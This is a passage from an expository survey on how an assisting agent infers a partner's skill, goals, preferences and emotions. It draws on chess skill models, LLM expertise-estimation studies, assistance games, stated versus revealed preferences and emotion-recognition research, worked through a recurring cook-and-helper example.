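This lets us compare watching with asking. Suppose 80% of people who can turn an omelette say they can, and so do 50% of people who can't. Their answers would correlate 0.30 with the skill, about the average in Zell and Krizan's synthesis. A "yes" would raise the estimated probability of mastery from 0.4 to 0.52, whereas seeing one successful omelette raises it to 0.75, before counting anything the cook learns by making it. But asking takes two seconds, and the helper can also ask about soufflés, which the cook may never make while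 the helper is watching.

Knowledge tracing assumes that the helper knows what the cook was trying to do. If the cook has announced an omelette and it breaks, the estimated probability that the cook has mastered omelettes falls from 0.4 to 0.08, before accounting for anything learned from the attempt. If there was a 30% chance that the cook wanted scrambled eggs, the estimate falls only to 0.22. The basic method also ignores forgetting and partial skill, and someone must first divide cooking into separate skills.

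### Chess models that play at a chosen level

The Elo rating summarizes a chess player's overall skill in a single number, from roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest. The Maia models predict the move that a player with a given rating will make, including mistakes. The original Maia, from 2020, used a separate neural network for each band of ratings. Maia-2 uses one network for all ratings and takes the player's rating as an input.

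Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) introduced Maia-3 in *Chessformer*. The model represents a player's rating as a mixture of two learned vectors, one for a rating of 0 and one for 5000. A rating of 1500 is 70% the first vector and 30% the second. They compared Maia-3 with earlier models on 884,049 positions from fast online games, leaving out the first ten moves and moves made under time pressure.

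| Model | Human moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Maia (2020) | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 (2024) | 52.0% |
| Allie, with search (2025) | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 (2026) | 57.1% |

Chess players usually have 20 or more legal moves, and two people with the same rating often choose differently, so no model could predict close to 100% of moves. Maia-3 also takes the previous seven positions as input, which the two earlier Maia models did not use. This improved its predictions substantially, presumably because a player's recent moves indicate their plan.

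Models like these can also estimate an unknown player's skill. *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (2025) notes that they give the probability of a move at each skill level, which can be used in Bayes' rule to infer the player's level. Estimates from only a few moves are unreliable, though. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) used simpler models to sort players into seven skill groups after eight moves by each side, and was right at most 31.7% of the time. Openings are probably weak evidence, because a beginner can memorise them.

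Predicting a particular person takes more data. According to *Matilda* (2026), adjusting Maia to an individual improves its predictions by four or five percentage points, but needs at least 5,000 of that person's games. With about 1,000, the unadjusted model is often better. A newer method, Maia4All, starts from similar players and needs only about 20 games. A kitchen helper should likewise start with what cooks of a similar level do, and adapt slowly to the individual cook.

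### What performance leaves out

A player can play weakly despite having the relevant knowledge. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2 in positions where it blunders at a low rating setting but finds the best move at a high one. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a piece, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96% accurate at every skill setting, which suggests that the network still represented threats at the low setting, even though it chose moves that didn't address them.

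Retraining only the network's last layer raised the share of best moves at the lowest skill setting from 14.4% to 82.8%. Some of that improvement could have come from the new training, but a layer trained only on the highest skill setting kept most of it.

This finding is about a model, and a real beginner may simply not see the threat. It is still a reason not to treat a simulated novice as a guide to what novices know. People can also know how to do something and still do it badly. A cook may know that eggs need a low heat but burn them because the phone rang, and a lesson on heat would not help them.

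### Judging expertise from conversation

A chat assistant rarely sees its partner perform a task, so it has to judge expertise mostly from what the person writes. Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026), in *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, gave seven LLMs years of a company's Slack messages and asked them to estimate what each employee knew. The estimates differed from 27 people's ratings of their own knowledge by an average of 21 to 33 points out of 100, depending on the model, and having more messages from someone barely improved them.

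Models can also look more accurate than they are by guessing a middle level of knowledge. *RecQuest* (2025) tested how well models estimate people's knowledge from conversations with a recommendation system. The best model reached 52% accuracy, but it called too many people "intermediate" and often missed the novices and experts, who most need different treatment.

*ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) estimates users' expertise from their typing rhythm as well as their wording, on the theory that experts type technical terms faster and more steadily. Forty students asked a chatbot 1,270 questions about chemistry, computer science and business, and rated their own expertise on each from 1 to 5. When an LLM was given both the wording and the typing rhythm, its estimates differed from the students' ratings by 0.40 points on average, compared with 0.49 for wording alone and 1.16 for the best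 earlier method.

The comparison makes the new system look better than it is. Just over half the questions came from self-described novices, so answering "novice" every time would have given an error of only 0.95, lower than the earlier method's. The LLM also saw ten examples of the same person's questions with that person's own ratings, so it relied partly on direct reports. In the study's other main result, satisfaction rose from 3.71 to 4.36 out of 5 when answers were adapted to the level the students had reported. This is good evidence for adapting answers to expertise, but it doesn't show that inferred levels would work as well.

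Asking the partner a question or two seems to help a lot. In Cao and Huang's *Clarify User Expertise* (2026), people played someone at one of five levels of expertise, using a list of what that person would know. An existing method that asked no questions identified the level 16% to 20% of the time, no better than chance. A system that asked targeted questions, an average of about 1.2 per conversation, was right 56% to 77% of the time. The low baseline is partly a result of the design, because the opening queries came from standard test sets and their wording couldn't reveal the level. But wording also fails to reveal the level when a real novice pastes in a sentence full of jargon. The questions tested what people knew instead of asking them to rate themselves.

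### The cost of getting it wrong

An assistant that underestimates someone explains what they already know. If it overestimates them, it may use ideas they can't follow or leave out a warning they need. *KnowSim* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured wasted explanations using simulated users with explicit records of what they knew. Across nine LLMs, 65% of the concepts that assistants explained to novices were wasted, because the user lacked the background or had too much to take in. For advanced users, 89% of the explanations covered things they already knew.

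No model was best for everyone. DeepSeek V4 taught the simulated novices the most but was among the worst for overloading them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did best overall with advanced users. The advanced users had little left to learn, so some repetition was unavoidable. The simulator's choice of the better assistant or teaching style matched the results of 705 sessions with real people in 73% to 74% of the clearer comparisons, which supports its rankings more than its exact percentages.

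Giving unneeded advice and withholding needed advice are rarely equally bad. Suppose the helper is 77.5% sure the cook knows not to pour water on burning oil. A needless warning loses 1 point because it irritates the cook, and failing to give a needed one loses 20. Warning the cook then loses 0.775 points on average and staying silent loses 0.225 × 20 = 4.5, so the helper should give the warning. It should stay silent only if it is more than 95% sure the cook knows. For a tip on chopping onions, where either mistake loses 1 point, the cut-off is 50%, so a helper that is 77.5% sure the cook knows the tip should stay silent.

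## Combining what partners say with what they do

A cook can teach the helper to pick ripe tomatoes by describing them or by choosing some while the helper watches. *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) compared telling and showing in a game with 164 pairs of people. In each of ten rounds, the learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. Learners could see the colours and shapes but not the points. Between rounds, a teacher who knew the points either sent the learner messages or replayed the round while the learner watched.

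Circles gained points, squares lost points and triangles were worth nothing. The colour of a circle or square determined how many points it gained or lost. Some teachers could see the learner's screen. Others saw only the points, so they knew that an object was worth 8 points but not that it was a pink circle.

| Condition | Mean final score |
|---|---|
| Messages, teacher sees the colours and shapes | 100 |
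| Messages, teacher sees only the points | 59 |
| Demonstrations, teacher sees the colours and shapes | 98 |
| Demonstrations, teacher sees only the points | 105 |
| No teacher | 59 |
| No teacher, but the player sees the points | 168 |

Teachers who couldn't see the colours and shapes resorted to messages such as "top left corner is the best", which were little use when the layout changed in the next round. Their learners did no better than people with no teacher. Most demonstrators simply collected as many points as they could, which they could do just as well without the colours.

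When teachers could see the learner's screen, telling and showing led to about the same score. Learners who watched demonstrations learned that circles in general were good, but only those who read messages gave enough weight to the most valuable combination, such as pink circles. A teacher who collects three circles for 18 points doesn't reveal that two of them were worth 8 each and the other only 2. The researchers suggest demonstrating first and then correcting the details in words.

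A follow-up by Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), *Show or tell?*, varied how complicated the rule was. The objects came in eight kinds. A simple rule might be that all the blue ones were good, and a harder one was "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". Among 416 participants, language conveyed the rules better than demonstration, and its advantage grew as the rules became more complex. People who learned from demonstrations tended to settle on a rule simpler than the real one.

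In a second experiment, with 568 participants, some of the teachers could not see the colours and shapes. This badly impaired teaching by language but left demonstration largely unaffected. With the harder rule, teachers found demonstrating easy, but their learners found the task difficult because they had to work out the rule themselves.

### What carries over to an artificial learner

Language might teach better than demonstration only because people share so many words and habits of explanation. Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023), in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, tested this with neural networks that started with no shared language and had to invent one. Demonstrations prepared the student better for rules it hadn't met in training when there were three colours and three shapes, but the invented language did better with four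 or more of each. Its performance also dropped less when the teacher had seen fewer examples.

Language probably keeps its advantage over demonstration on harder tasks when the learners are artificial. The point at which it overtakes demonstration will probably differ, though, because each pair of networks trained together for 128,000 games, while a cook and a helper have had no such practice.

The need for a shared view should also apply to artificial helpers. A helper with a black-and-white camera can't follow "Use the pink ones", and a chat assistant that can't see the user's screen has much the same problem. But the human experiments allowed messages in only one direction. A helper can ask "Which ones?", and a question like that might have helped many of the teachers who saw only the points.

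Human learners also interpret a demonstration using their own expectations, such as which rules are simple and what a teacher would choose to show. An artificial learner has these expectations only if its training or its designer supplied them. Without them, it may learn less from watching than the people in these experiments did.

### Treating words and acts as choices

To combine a sentence with a trip to the fridge, the helper needs to measure both on the same scale. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat anything a person says or does as a choice that roughly serves what they want. A designer has to specify the options the person was choosing from, and what each option would lead the robot to do. The Boltzmann rule then gives the probability of each choice:

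P(choice | reward) ∝ exp(β × reward of what the choice leads to)

Suppose a cook switches the helper off as it carries a pan across the room, leaving it standing still. The cook's only alternative was to do nothing, and then the pan would have arrived. The helper can therefore infer that the cook preferred no pan to that pan, just as if the cook had compared the two directly.

A robot can also interpret language by considering what else the person could have said. If it is told "Do not go into the water", it could obey by standing still. But someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so, and the robot can infer that they didn't want this. The state of a room can also be evidence of people's choices. If a carpet beside a paved path is spotless, people have probably been avoiding it on purpose, so the robot should too.

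The designer usually has to guess which options the person had, which is risky. If the cook takes white bread because it is the only kind left, a helper that assumes there was also brown will learn a preference that doesn't exist. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

### The cook asks for a bowl

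After the cook's trip to the fridge, the helper gave soup a probability of 0.07, an omelette 0.51 and a salad 0.42. The cook now says "Could you pass me a bowl?" Soup needs a bowl for serving and a salad needs one for tossing, so the helper estimates that a cook making either would ask for one 60% of the time. Some people beat eggs in a bowl and others use a jug, so its estimate for a cook making an omelette is 30%.

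If the words and the act are independent given the goal, the helper can multiply their likelihoods:

P(goal | act, words) ∝ P(act | goal) × P(words | goal) × P(goal)

The three dishes began with equal priors, so the last term makes no difference here.

| Goal | P(fridge given goal) | P(asks for bowl given goal) | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | 0.12 | 0.6 | 0.072 | 0.09 |
| Omelette | 0.88 | 0.3 | 0.264 | 0.34 |
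| Salad | 0.73 | 0.6 | 0.438 | 0.57 |

Based on the trip alone, the omelette was the most likely dish. Based on the request alone, soup and salad would have tied at 0.40 each, so a helper that ignored the trip would be as likely to fetch the big pot as the lettuce. Together, the trip and the request make the salad most likely, because it is the only dish that explains both fairly well.

"Independent given the goal" means that, for a given dish, knowing what the cook does doesn't help the helper predict what the cook will say. This is often only roughly true. A cook standing at the fridge with full hands will ask for whatever is out of reach, so the request depends on where the cook is as well as on the dish. The helper can allow for this by estimating how likely the words are given both the goal and the act.

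Repetition is a more serious problem. Suppose the cook now says "soup", with the same 80% reliability as in the earlier example. The probability of soup rises from 9% to 45%. The helper says "Sorry?" and the cook says "soup" again. If the helper counts this as independent evidence, the probability rises to 87%. But if the first answer was wrong, perhaps because the cook is about to drop that plan, the second is probably wrong for the same reason, so the repetition mostly shows that the helper heard correctly.

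The formula also lets each type of evidence have its own β, so a helper can treat a cook's words as more or less reliable than their movements. In experiments on which type of feedback to request, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were most informative at first and comparisons between two options became more informative later. They also point out that a person's choice of feedback type is itself evidence. If a cook grabs the helper's arm instead of speaking, the helper was probably about to do something bad enough to need stopping at once.

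### Assistance games

In practice, the cook knows the helper is there and may choose both words and actions to influence it, whereas the discussion so far has treated the helper as an observer who also hears remarks. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this interaction as a cooperative game between a person and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot starts with a prior over the possible functions and updates it as they play.

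This setup gives the robot a reason to learn and the person a reason to teach, without a separate rule for either. It also keeps the robot from copying the person's wants as its own. A robot that sees people reach for coffee every morning should learn to make coffee for them rather than to want coffee itself.

An example from the paper shows why a person might act differently when a robot is learning from them. The person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. If the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48, they would make two paperclips when working alone. A robot that starts with no information about the person's tastes, and assumes people act as if alone, would then estimate the value of a paperclip at about 0.75. It would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to this person. If the person instead makes one of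 each, their own two items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

#### A limit on what literal observers can learn

Sometimes a robot that assumes people act as if they were working alone cannot learn a person's goal at all. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) illustrates this with a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. The person can place the next block beside a stack or on top of it. For shape A, it must go beside the stack. Shape B needs a block in each place, so the person can start with either.

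A person who wants A will certainly put the block at the side, while one who wants B has a 50% chance of doing so. Seeing a block at the side therefore raises the probability of A from b to 2b / (1 + b). A probability of 25% rises to 40%, so the robot goes on to build B. If the person puts the block on top instead, the robot is sure of B. Nothing the person can do at this step will get them shape A, and assuming that the person is more careful doesn't change this.

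The solution is for each player to consider how the other will interpret the move. A person who wants B puts the block on top, because nobody could mistake that for A. The robot accounts for this and interprets a block at the side as a request for A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning is enough to find an optimal strategy for tasks where each goal has a move that can identify it this way.

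The robot will sometimes be wrong about people who aren't signalling. Say the person wants A 25% of the time. A robot that takes every move literally always builds B, and is wrong 25% of the time. A robot that looks for signals is never wrong about people who signal. But if people who aren't signalling choose the side half the time when they want B, it is wrong about them 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5% of the time. It therefore does better overall than the literal robot only if more than a third of people signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that looking for signals is still worthwhile because it gives people more control over the robot. This seems right for regular partners, who can learn how it will interpret their moves, but less so for strangers.

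#### Assistance games at a larger scale

Assistance games are hard to solve because the assistant has to plan for every goal the person might have. Earlier versions had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft, where the goal could be any of more than 10^400 possible houses. One neural network predicts what the person will do and which blocks belong in the house, and a search procedure uses these predictions to choose the assistant's moves.

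With a simulated builder, the assistant placed about a quarter of each house and reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for an expert human. They particularly liked how it learned from corrections. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often removed the rest.

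The assistant could only be as good as the simulated builder it trained with. Builders that only maximised reward worked much faster than real people and predicted their moves badly. Builders that imitated recordings of five people predicted moves well but worked too slowly. Builders that combined imitation with planning matched people best.

### Understanding requests in context

Laidlaw's assistant learned only from what players did. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built one, called CLIPS, that also uses what they say. It extends inverse planning by assuming that the person has a joint plan for both of them:

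1. For each possible goal, CLIPS works out a plan for the person and the assistant together.
2. It assumes that the person will carry out their own part of the plan and may mention a few important steps aloud.
3. An LLM estimates how likely the person's actual words would be as a way of expressing those steps.
4. CLIPS multiplies this by the probability of the person's actions and updates its probability for each goal.
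5. It then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals that are still possible.

In one household problem, a person puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The sentence contains no number, but the plates imply three of each. In a puzzle with gems behind locked doors, CLIPS can't tell which of two gems the person wants, so it unlocks the door that leads to both.

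CLIPS doesn't treat its own actions as evidence of the person's goal, a precaution that applies to any helper that uses a joint plan. Otherwise, it might infer from its own inactivity that the person wants something that needs no help.

The researchers tested CLIPS on 55 problems and asked 100 people to judge the puzzles. The table gives the average probability that each method assigned to the true goal.

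| Evidence used | Door puzzles | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Words and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Human judges, given both | 0.67 | – |

In the puzzles, assistants that used only words took 26% longer to reach the goal than CLIPS did, and those that used only actions took 68% longer. The size of the gap depends on the problems, which the researchers designed to include ambiguous requests. It would be much smaller in a kitchen where the cook always announces the dish. The assistants also worked with a simulated partner, and CLIPS had to check every possible goal, with at most 12 to check.

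Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, remove the fixed list of goals. Their system, REVOIR, uses an LLM to write possible intentions as sentences and score how well each fits the conversation. Unlike CLIPS, it can also ask questions, and it weighs what an answer would add against the burden of asking. In simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. LLMs also simulated the users, so real people may answer less helpfully.

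REVOIR also treats acting as a way to gather evidence, since a user may correct a mistake without being asked. Suppose a question causes the cook 1 point of annoyance and having to correct the helper causes 2. If the helper starts preparing for a salad, it has a 43% chance of being wrong, so the expected annoyance is 0.43 × 2 = 0.86 points. This is slightly better than asking, provided that the cook's correction names the right dish and the helper hasn't yet done something it can't undo, such as dressing the lettuce.

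Corrections also need interpreting. Mirsky and colleagues point out that feedback can be about a particular action, a wrong guess about the goal, a general preference or the limits of acceptable help. If the helper brings the frying pan and the cook says "No!", the cook may want it later, may not be making an omelette, may hate that pan, or may prefer to fetch their own pans. A helper that always takes "No!" to mean it guessed the wrong goal will stop believing the cook is making an omelette even when that guess was correct.

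### When words and choices disagree

Multiplying likelihoods works when a partner's words and actions come from the same wish and differ only because of noise. But a person can sincerely want one thing and keep choosing another. Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which are what people say they want, and revealed preferences, which are what their choices imply.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest may be hoping somebody will take it away. If the guest had finished a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably be fine.

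They model a user of a social media platform as two decision-makers. An impulsive self moves on to the next post whenever the current one is tempting enough, which happens with probability p. Otherwise, a long-term self decides whether to stay. After each post, the long-term self still wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, it gets no value from further posts. On average, the user sees 1 / (1 − q) posts that the long-term self wants and p / (1 − p) posts that it doesn't.

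Suppose each wanted post is worth 2 points, and the time spent on any post would be worth 1 point elsewhere.

| Content | q | p | Wanted posts | Unwanted posts | Total posts | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Even more tempting | 0.8 | 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | −4 |
| More worthwhile | 0.9 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |

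Making the content more tempting or more worthwhile lengthens visits, but only making it more worthwhile leaves the user better off. A platform that measures only the length of visits can't distinguish the two. If it keeps making the content more tempting, the net value to the user eventually becomes negative. The long-term self, which decides whether to visit at all, then chooses not to, so the user never sees the 14 posts in the table, and the platform suddenly loses someone who had seemed to be one of its keenest users.

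The model explains how a company that sincerely wants to please its users could still serve them badly, but it doesn't show how common this is. It also assumes that the long-term self's wishes are the user's real ones, which is a moral assumption as well as a psychological one. Enjoying a silly video arguably has some value, even if the person later wishes they had gone to bed.

#### Engagement on Twitter

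Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the stated preferences of 806 Twitter users with preferences inferred from their behaviour. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them, for example by replying or lingering for at least two minutes. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from.

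The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, both by 0.24, and left readers feeling worse about that side, by 0.17. Yet users didn't prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked for them. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spend more time on the site with this algorithm than with a chronological list, so the time people spent and the ratings they gave favoured different rankings.

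The comparison with recent tweets is useful because people choose which accounts to follow. If the algorithm's list is angrier than the recent tweets from those accounts, the user's choice of accounts can't explain the difference.

The researchers also listed the tweets each user said they most wanted to see. These tweets contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but they may also have agreed more with the user's existing views, a possible drawback of relying on what people say. This part of the study was exploratory, and nobody used the list as their feed, so it can't show whether people would have been happier with it.

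### How far to trust each source

The best reason to trust behaviour is that it requires the person to give something up. A cook who walks across town for better tomatoes shows how much they care about tomatoes more convincingly than one who says so. Behaviour also includes habits that people have never put into words, and it is harder than words to adjust to look good.

People can talk about situations that have never come up, and they can explain their choices. When they have time to think, they may also consider consequences that they ignore when tired or tempted.

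How much weight the agent should give to words and actions also depends on what it is trying to learn. If it is judging the cook's skill, a successful omelette is better evidence than a confident claim. If it is predicting tonight's dinner, the cook's actions usually become the better evidence as the evening goes on, because eggs in the pan are closer to the outcome than an announcement made an hour ago. If it is inferring the cook's values, a choice deserves a lot of weight when the cook had time to think, real alternatives and no particular temptation. When the cook grabbed the nearest snack at midnight, what they say about healthy eating probably deserves more weight than the snack.

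### Finding the reason for a conflict

When a partner's words and actions seem to conflict, the helper may be mistaken. A cook who announces soup and takes out eggs may be making egg-drop soup, so the helper should first check whether some goal explains both the statement and the action. If none does, it can consider four common explanations for the conflict.

| Explanation | Typical signs | A sensible response |
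|---|---|---|
| Error | It happens once, and the cook corrects it on noticing | Point it out |
| Weakness of will | It recurs in tempting situations, and the cook regrets it or tries to prevent it | Offer help the cook has agreed to beforehand |
| Changed mind | Later choices fit the new behaviour, and the cook stands by it | Update the record |
| Concealment | The cook's words depend on who is listening, or the cook gains if people believe them | Give the words less weight, without exposing the cook |

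Timing helps an agent tell a change of mind from an error. If the cook says "soup" and reaches for the lettuce ten minutes later, the plan may well have changed. If the cook says "soup" with the lettuce already in hand, an error is more likely.

Weakness of will means acting against one's own considered judgement, and recognising it usually takes several observations. Suppose the cook says they want to cook on weekdays, but orders pizza on five weekdays out of ten. They ordered it on four of the five evenings when they got home late, and on one of the other five. The helper compares two explanations. If the cook gives in when tired, the helper expects pizza on 80% of late evenings and 20% of others. If the cook no longer cares about cooking, it expects pizza on half of all evenings, late or not. This pattern is about seven times as likely under the first explanation, so a helper that started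 at even odds should now be 87% sure that the cook gives in when tired.

But a cook who is happy to have pizza on late evenings would produce the same pattern. To tell these cooks apart, the helper needs to see how they treat their own behaviour. One who asks the helper to hide the pizza menu, or who complains about the order the next morning, probably sees ordering pizza as a lapse. One who says "I meant weekdays when I'm home by six" had a preference with an unstated exception.

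Concealment is the hardest to recognise, because someone who is hiding something may also control what the helper sees. It is easiest to spot when the cook says different things to different people. If the cook tells a guest that dessert is fruit, then quietly asks the helper for the cake tin, the request is better evidence of what dessert will be. The cook is probably planning a surprise, so the helper should bring the tin without mentioning cake.

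## Modelling a partner's emotions

When the cook snaps "No!", they may be reacting to the frying pan or to the day they've had. The cook's mood also affects how much a question will annoy them. So the helper has a practical reason to estimate what the cook feels, even if its only job is to help with dinner.

### What to estimate, and what to check it against

The helper can look for a named emotion, such as irritation, or place the feeling on two scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, which some researchers call activation, runs from calm to excited. The two scales are enough to decide whether to save a question for later. But irritation and fear are both unpleasant and high in arousal, so a helper that records only valence and arousal can't tell whether the cook is irritated with the pan or afraid of the flames in it.

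A single emotion label can also mislead, because people often feel several things at once. Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 accounts of recent emotional events in *CAREBench* and let people choose as many labels as they liked for their own feelings. Those who reported negative emotions chose 3.4 labels on average, and those who reported positive ones chose about four.

Researchers usually check an estimate of someone's emotion by asking the person, which means either interrupting the event or relying on a distorted memory of it. Some first play people a recording of themselves, which helps them remember but also shows them what an onlooker would have seen.

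*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) used two collections of recorded speech that differ in this way. It measured agreement between speakers and outside listeners with a concordance coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for none.

| When speakers rated themselves | Agreement on valence | Agreement on arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Just after a two-minute monologue | 0.35 | −0.18 |
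| After watching the recording | 0.78 | 0.56 |

El-Tawil and colleagues think the recordings probably explain the difference. But the second collection was also acted, and actors presumably make their feelings easier to see. Either way, a system that agrees well with people's ratings of their own recordings may match what they felt at the time much less closely.

### Reading the signs

An agent can estimate a partner's emotion from signs in their face, voice, body or words. Much face-reading software relies on the psychologist Paul Ekman's claim, based on cross-cultural research, that people everywhere recognise the expressions of a few basic emotions. *From seeing to showing* lists these as happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise.

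Bodily signals such as heart rate and sweating tend to reveal arousal better than valence, and they also change for reasons unrelated to emotion. A cook who has spent twenty minutes over a hot stove will have a fast pulse and damp palms whatever their mood.

Voice and text are also suited to different dimensions of emotion. El-Tawil and colleagues trained models on podcast clips that listeners had labelled, then tested them on the monologues. A speech model was better at matching listeners' ratings of arousal, with a concordance of 0.48, and a text model was better at valence, with 0.64. Against the speakers' own ratings, concordance fell to 0.03 for arousal and 0.31 for valence. The models had learned how speakers sound to others, which for arousal was almost unrelated to what the speakers reported.

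An LLM predicted valence much better when speakers were talking about something that mattered to them. Its predictions had a concordance of 0.8 with the speakers' ratings for the monologues it scored as most personally significant, and near zero for the least significant. The exact numbers are uncertain, because the same LLM scored the significance and the researchers checked only a tenth of those scores for obvious errors. Still, the helper should probably trust its reading of emotion in "My mother's coming tonight" more than in a remark about the price of leeks.

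### How much a face can show

In 2019 Lisa Feldman Barrett and four other researchers, who had started with differing views, reviewed the evidence on six emotions in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but not regularly enough for anyone to tell from a face alone what someone feels. Barrett has estimated that people scowl in roughly 30% of angry episodes. People also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache, and expressions vary between cultures and situations.

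Even professional actors vary in the facial expressions they use to portray the same emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that covered 13 kinds of emotion. Only fear, happiness and surprise had facial patterns that were even moderately reliable and specific.

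In a reply to the review the same year, Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner argued that looking for six emotions in fixed facial poses was too narrow a test, because people express many more emotions and use the voice and body as well as the face. In 2021 Cowen and others used a neural network to find 16 facial expressions in six million online videos from 144 countries. Particular expressions tended to go with particular situations, such as weddings or fireworks, and the pattern was similar around the world. This is good evidence that expressions aren't arbitrary. But nobody asked the people in the videos how they felt, and the network had learned its categories from observers' ratings, so the study can't show how often people's expressions match what they feel.

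The two sides agree that a single photograph of a face is not enough to infer an emotion. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions*, which takes an evolutionary view, also accepts that envy, jealousy and regret seem to have no distinctive facial expression.

The helper must decide how far a scowl should change its estimate of whether the cook is irritated. Suppose the cook is irritated 10% of the time, scowls in 30% of irritated moments, and scowls in 10% of other moments because of steam or small print. A scowl then raises the probability of irritation from 10% to 25%. If the cook doesn't scowl, the probability falls only to 8%, because most irritated moments don't produce a scowl.

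### Reasoning from the situation

The other method starts from what has happened to the person. According to appraisal theories, emotions come from how a person evaluates an event against their goals and expectations (appraisal). A cook who breaks an omelette, for example, will mind if they wanted an omelette but not if they wanted scrambled eggs. Appraisal may also shape facial expressions. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes the view that separate appraisals produce separate elements of an expression, so raised eyebrows, for instance, might show only that something was unexpected.

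Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2015), in *Affective cognition*, tested whether people use appraisal to work out what others feel. They had 100 people watch stick figures spin a wheel with three cash prizes, then rate how strongly each figure felt eight emotions. The researchers tried seven features of the result as predictors, including how narrowly the figure had missed a different prize. Three were enough to predict most of the ratings:

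- the amount won
- the prediction error, which is the amount won minus the average amount that the wheel pays
- the size of the prediction error, whether it was a gain or a loss, which lets a shortfall count for more than an equal windfall

A wheel with equal chances of $20, $60 and $100 pays $60 on average, so winning $60 is no surprise. If the prizes are $60, $80 and $100, the same $60 is $20 less than expected, and observers will predict some disappointment.

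The ratings of eight emotions also mostly reduced to two dimensions. The first, which the researchers identified as valence, accounted for 59% of the variation and had a correlation of 0.74 with the prediction error. The second, which resembled arousal, accounted for another 16%. The ratings may have reduced to so few dimensions partly because a wheel of fortune gives people little reason to feel guilty or jealous.

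In another experiment, 122 people saw the figure's emotions but not the prize, and judged how likely each prize was. Bayes' rule, applied to the results of the first experiment, predicted their answers closely. In two further experiments, people saw the prize together with a facial expression or a remark. A model that combined both cues predicted their judgements better than models that used only one.

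#### Adding choices and other people

Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, extended this approach to a television game in which two players compete for a pot of money. Each secretly chooses to split or steal. If both split, they share the pot. If one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. The model predicts a player's emotions in three stages:

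1. It uses inverse planning to infer from the player's choice what they value and expect. Besides money, they may dislike ending up with less than the other player, dislike ending up with more, and care what the audience concludes about each of these.
2. It compares the outcome with those values and expectations. It also works out what would have happened if either player had chosen differently.
3. It converts the results into strengths for 20 emotions, using weights learned from the predictions of 554 people.

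The researchers then tested the model on 1,512 other people's predictions for 20 new players, each with a photograph and a short description. They also tested two simpler versions.

| Model | Agreement with people's predictions |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.85 |
| Doesn't learn anything from the player's choice | 0.76 |
| Considers only money | 0.66 |

The model based only on money predicted social emotions such as envy and guilt poorly, as expected, but it also did badly on joy. People predicted about as much joy for a player who shared a pot as for one who stole all of it, even though stealing paid twice as much. The full model could also distinguish between people in the same position. Both the model and the human observers predicted more envy for a software engineer who had split and lost everything than for a city councillor who had done the same, because they inferred that the engineer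 cared more about not being taken advantage of.

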